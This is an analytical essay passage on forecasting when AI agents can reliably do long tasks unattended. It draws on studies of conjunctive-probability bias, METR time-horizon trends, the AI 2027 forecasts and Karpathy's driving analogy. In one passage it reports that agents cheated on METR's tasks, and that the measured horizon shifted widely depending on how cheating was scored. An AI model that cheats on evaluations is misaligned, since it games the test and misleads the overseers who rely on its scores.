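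### Why people expect too much of a chain

People tend to overestimate how well a whole system will work, even when they know how well each part works. Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet had only a 48% chance of winning (0.9^7), compared with 50% for the single draw.

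Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained this result in 1974 as *anchoring*. People start from the 90% and adjust downwards, but not far enough. Anchoring also makes them underestimate the chance that at least one of many parts will fail. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that developing a new product requires every step in a series to succeed, so people will be too confident that the project will succeed or finish on time.

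Knowing the parts better may not make estimates of the whole much more accurate. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, let 29 students learn the mix of marbles in several boxes by watching draws. The students then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once, and their estimates were 18 percentage points too high on average. After a second round of watching, they judged single boxes more accurately but still overestimated the pairs by 17 points. In another experiment, showing students the separate probabilities while they answered reduced the error.

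Most of the students seemed to average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one. If the lower figure gets 80% of the weight, two parts that work 80% and 95% of the time average 83%, while the true probability that both work is 76%. An average can never fall below the weakest part's figure, however many parts there are. Engineers forecasting real systems may do better than students with marbles, but the Saturn V's preliminary goals show how easy it is to miss that a whole system is much less reliable than its parts when each part's figure is high.

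People are also too optimistic about their own schedules, even when they know that similar work ran late. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

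When Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud, most described how the work would go and paid little attention to how long earlier work had taken. People stopped underestimating the time when the researchers told them to connect their past experience to the prediction. Observers predicting for someone else overestimated it. An engineer planning a robot may therefore expect it to work too soon, while an outsider who has watched three robot companies fail may expect it to take too long.

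Unlike the students, many technology forecasters have something to sell. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, argues that promoters of large projects often understate costs and delays on purpose to get approval. One engineer told a consultant that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg and Kahneman once debated whether such deception or honest optimism caused overruns, and eventually agreed that both do, with deception mattering more as the money and political pressure increase.

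In these cases, forecasts seem to have depended partly on what the forecaster stood to gain. Carmakers announcing driverless fleets had a reason to please investors, while the speech researchers of 1997 kept their pessimistic survey private. A forecaster should trust a company's launch date less than an estimate from someone who gains nothing by it, but the students' theses show that even a disinterested estimate may be too early.

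### Listing too many stages

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain's stages on paper avoids these errors but can introduce another. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

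Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such estimates. People judge each stage's probability as it looks today instead of assuming that the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid assigning very high probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the total.

Suppose six things must happen before a company lets an office agent pay its bills alone, and each looks 70% likely. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 12%. But one better model might improve the agent's reading, error-checking and resistance to fraud together. If the first success raised the chance of each of the others to 95%, the chance of all six would be 54%. Forecasters who listed the separate skills needed for Go or protein folding could also have made the mistake of treating them as independent, when one new system supplied them together.

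*Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article, allows that Silver's 2% may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer error was keeping the later stages at 50% even after assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people fail to multiply probabilities. Outside the laboratory, stages often depend on one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities would often be wrong.

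Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of being revived after being frozen at death. Kaufman (2016) defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replying that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one likely route to revival. He adds that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and that multiplying these rates works much better than guessing the total. Writing out the steps also helps to counter the planning fallacy. But Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to imagine several unlikely successes and then revise the remaining probabilities as much as one would after seeing those successes happen.

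## Forecasts of AI agents on long tasks

Most forecasters of AI agents extend a measured trend, or start from a benchmark and add time for the abilities it leaves out. Few multiply a chain of probabilities. Many of those who expect later dates instead reason by analogy with driverless cars.

### Extending METR's trend

The simplest method takes the longest 50% horizon METR has measured, assumes a doubling time and calculates when agents will reach some longer task. Metavert gives METR's fit since 2023 as a doubling every 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), and uses it to project week-long tasks by late 2026 and month-long tasks by mid-2027. GPT-6 Astra has since reached about a working week. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take two more doublings. That is about seven months at the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal reports, or 14 months at the old seven-month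 rate.

The fast rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Spending on it can grow several-fold in a year while that share is small, but after that it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. METR's November results show no slowdown yet, since the doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

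A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, but it endorsed none of these figures. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 18 months of progress.

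METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%. If that is right, AI would reach each higher standard of reliability after a roughly fixed delay. METR doesn't convert horizons into a date for unattended work, and it warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

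Cotra suggests that the length of a task may stop mattering beyond a few weeks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split between people, but a year-long software project is usually a collection of shorter jobs. So agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

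The word "consistently" matters. A 2,000-hour project contains 25 pieces of 80 hours each. If agents complete each piece correctly 99% of the time and failures are independent, they finish the project 78% of the time. At 80% per piece, they almost never finish without someone to find and fix the failures.

### Adding time for missing abilities

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its main milestone was the *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

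*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extended METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with the horizon doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years on tasks like METR's.

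They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that progress would accelerate even without help from AI, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two, and that METR's doubling time had recently shortened. This assumption has a large effect:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
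| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 working months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

These dates don't include Lifland and Jurkovic's adjustments for cost, speed and AI's help with research. The required horizon makes little difference in the last column, where an 80-fold increase delays the date by only eight months. That column assumes that doubling times shrink, so they can never add up to more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, and the horizon would become infinite in December 2028.

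Recent evidence doesn't clearly show a change in how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is growing. Lifland and Jurkovic cited a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 onwards, and the latest figure is 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with a steady rate, though METR has changed its tasks in the meantime.

Their second method, *benchmarks and gaps*, comes much closer to forecasting a system from its parts. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that can be scored automatically, and predicts when AI will reach roughly the level of the best human on each problem. An extrapolation put this in 2026. The method then adds time for everything a superhuman coder needs that RE-Bench doesn't test. The table gives median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024. The last column gives the estimates of professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

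| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or other feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
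| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

A simulation then shortened these times on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

This method avoids some of the mistakes in the usual argument from parts. It lists the missing abilities, allows for ones nobody has listed, and treats the gaps as related, so that if one is easy to close, the others probably are too. But Lifland and Jurkovic had good data only for task length and cost. In relative terms, the forecasters differed most on working without feedback, which matters a great deal for unattended work, and on skills specific to AI companies.

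*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who objects that people are bad at guessing what a task requires, so they discover new gaps after closing the old ones. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general ability, but concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. Lifland allows 13% of the total for unlisted gaps. Driverless cars took ten years to go from working components to a public service, which suggests that this allowance is low.

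The forecast also had errors. In May 2025, after outside criticism, Lifland moved the medians of both models two years later, to 2029 and 2030. In December the group disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and had made the model's median about nine months too early. Lifland's overall forecast in April had been 2030, later than either model's median, to allow for factors outside the models.

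### From task length to speed-up

In December 2025, the group released a new model that predicts when AI will become an *automated coder*, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before then.

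METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this model for having 33 parameters and being extremely sensitive to one of them. That parameter determines whether each doubling is easier than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast.

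By August the AI Futures Project had decided that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It now preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't speed them up at all, so the project assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace.

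Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, and starting from that figure moves the date to autumn 2027. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, which comes from a METR study, moves it to spring 2030.

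The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring, but the group admits it may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. Uplift also measures people working with AI, so extrapolating it to the point where AI works alone assumes that removing the human fallback is no harder than the earlier steps, although it was much harder for driverless taxis.

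### The forecast of November 2026

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

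Their main evidence was an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, in which METR examined internal data and interviewed staff (凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026). On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. METR's central estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the questions were.

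METR also guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues added 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, to 1 and put the speed-up due to AI at a factor of about 1.7. With METR's lowest estimate, the factor would be 1.08. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

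Lifland and colleagues then tried several extrapolations, most of which gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched the speed-up of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, and the group hasn't worked out why. The unexpected speed-up is a good reason to consider earlier dates, but the model is a poor guide to exactly how early because it failed to predict that speed-up.

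Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and checkable answers, whereas a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. The evidence on whether models can do this conflicts. The August update cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas, but on tasks with checkable answers. In METR's November tests, however, models failed to design a useful evaluation.

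### The argument from driving

In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Karpathy said the industry was wrong to talk about the year of agents and should expect a decade of them. He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern, and thought existing agents lacked several necessary abilities, including remembering what people taught them and using a computer well.

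A good demonstration had also misled Karpathy. Around 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. About six more years passed before the public could hail a driverless car in some Phoenix suburbs.

He explained the delay as a "march of nines", in which each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that rate, the four nines between 90% and 99.999% would take seven to ten years. This is close to the decade he forecast for agents, though he described that forecast as an intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

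The march of nines and METR's trend are mathematically nearly the same claim. If each nine takes the same amount of time, the failure rate falls exponentially, as it does when horizons double at a steady pace. At a 3.6-month doubling time, each nine takes 12 months with a constant hazard rate and 20 months on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, which matches the faster end of Karpathy's recollection. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many nines the work requires and whether a benchmark measures them.

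In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2025) compared the mood of the AI industry in January 2025 with that of the self-driving industry in 2018. Lee believed then that driverless cars were about to become a large business. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. More than eight years later, Waymo's fleet is 7% of that number.

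Waymo opened a public service two years after that announcement. If agents in 2025 were where self-driving cars were in 2018, the first unattended agent services would begin around 2027, but in 2033 agents would still be working at a small fraction of the planned scale.

### Why software might be faster

Patel raised several objections with Karpathy. Driving teams spent years teaching cars to recognise objects and respond sensibly to the unfamiliar, whereas language models already have a good deal of common sense. Putting an agent in a new job might therefore be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Another copy of a model also costs far less than another car, and an agent can usually take longer to think than a car.

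Karpathy agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical. He doubted that language models provide as much without extra work as Patel suggested, because they still make many mistakes. He also argued that failures are as unacceptable in serious software as in driving, since one security flaw can expose millions of people's personal records. Programs that people write for fun don't have this problem.

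Running many copies of an agent also makes rare failures more frequent. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once every seven years of work, a thousand copies working at the same pace would together make one about every two and a half days.

Coding agents can also test and retry their work before anyone depends on it. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of one forecaster's views, suggests that good enough error recovery allows an unlimited horizon on software tasks that are easy to check. But the forecaster gives an automated coder only a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, with a median of mid-2031, because judgement is improving more slowly.

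Unlike driverless taxis, coding agents can earn money while still imperfect, because programmers can check their work. Within nine months of its release, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

Karpathy soon began to rely on such agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in Willison (2026), he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better models that kept working coherently on large tasks.

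Karpathy had changed his mind about AI agents that people supervise, but he still did not think agents could work alone. According to The Decoder, he compared their errors to those of sloppy junior developers and complained that they acted on wrong assumptions without asking. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that professional programmers remain as responsible for their software as before.

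### Work that nobody can easily check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

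METR's latest results fit this view. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that he welcomed the tests but wanted much more work on the question. According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in its own data. Hong's tests on real work also suggest such a gap.

These results show that the gap exists, but it may not last, since agents were also bad at long coding tasks until recently. The main uncertainty is how much training on problems with checkable answers improves performance on problems without them. If it helps a lot, METR's trend is a useful guide to progress on office work. If it doesn't, agents could prove theorems and rewrite programs for years before a company could leave them to plan a project or negotiate with a supplier.

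### A calculation for 40-hour tasks

A company might want an agent to do jobs that take a person a 40-hour week, and to get 99% of them right without supervision. In spring 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was at least 16 hours.

With a constant hazard rate, an agent's 50% horizon is 69 times its 99% horizon. To reach a 99% horizon of 40 hours, the agent would need a 50% horizon of 2,760 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from 16 hours. With a Weibull curve and k = 0.6, it would need about 46,000 hours, or 11.5 doublings. Starting instead from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours takes 1.3 fewer doublings in either case.

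| Starting horizon | Curve | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each | At 20 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | Constant hazard | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months | 12 years |
| 16 hours | Weibull, k = 0.6 | 11.5 | 46 months | 80 months | 19 years |
| 40 hours | Constant hazard | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months | 10 years |
| 40 hours | Weibull, k = 0.6 | 10.2 | 41 months | 71 months | 17 years |

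The last column uses METR's rate for Tesla's driving system. With a start date of November 2026 and the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the 40-hour rows give September 2028 and December 2029. With a doubling time of seven months, they give mid-2030 and late 2032.

METR's 80% horizons suggest that the constant-hazard dates are too early. Under a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be a third of the 50% horizon. For the six recent models in Metavert's table, the ratio is between a quarter and a tenth, and typically about a sixth. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Under METR's log-logistic curve, fitted to a ratio of a sixth, the 50% horizon would have to double 8.6 times from 40 hours. That would happen by mid-2029 at the latest doubling rate, or by late 2031 if each doubling takes seven months.

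The agent would be ready much sooner if the company could accept a 90% success rate instead of 99%. It would then need only 2.7 doublings with a constant hazard rate, or 4.5 on the Weibull curve. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would be ready between September 2027 and March 2028.

A checker that caught and repaired nine in ten of the agent's failures would have the same effect, because it would cut a 10% failure rate to 1%. It would save 12 months on the first curve and 20 on the second. The checker would have to be new, because METR's horizons already reflect the mistakes that agents find and fix themselves.

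All these dates apply to tasks like METR's. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's own use of AI, which would add five doublings. That is 18 months at the latest rate, or nearly three years if each doubling takes seven months. The calculation also treats all growth in the 50% horizon as growth in reliability. But an agent that always fails the same 2% of a company's jobs will never reach 99% reliability across all of them, however long its horizon on the rest.

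### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for that year in a survey by AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Score |
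| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |

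Even this unusually optimistic group underestimated progress on half of the measures. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected them later.

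Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew almost exactly as the forecasting model implied, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

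In August the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the group had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those of benchmark scores for mid-2025.

Fewer forecasts of unattended use can be scored. *AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants, and that these agents would ask users to confirm purchases, be impressive in chosen examples but unreliable in practice, and struggle to become popular. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably count this as correct. Although the scenario is known for its early dates, it was right about 2025 because it expected very little unattended use that year.

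Revenue is weak evidence of unattended use, because customers will pay for agents that they still have to supervise. Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents "just don't work", which proved too pessimistic for supervised coding within about two months. He expected it to take a decade, until 2035, to develop an agent that a company could employ like a member of staff.
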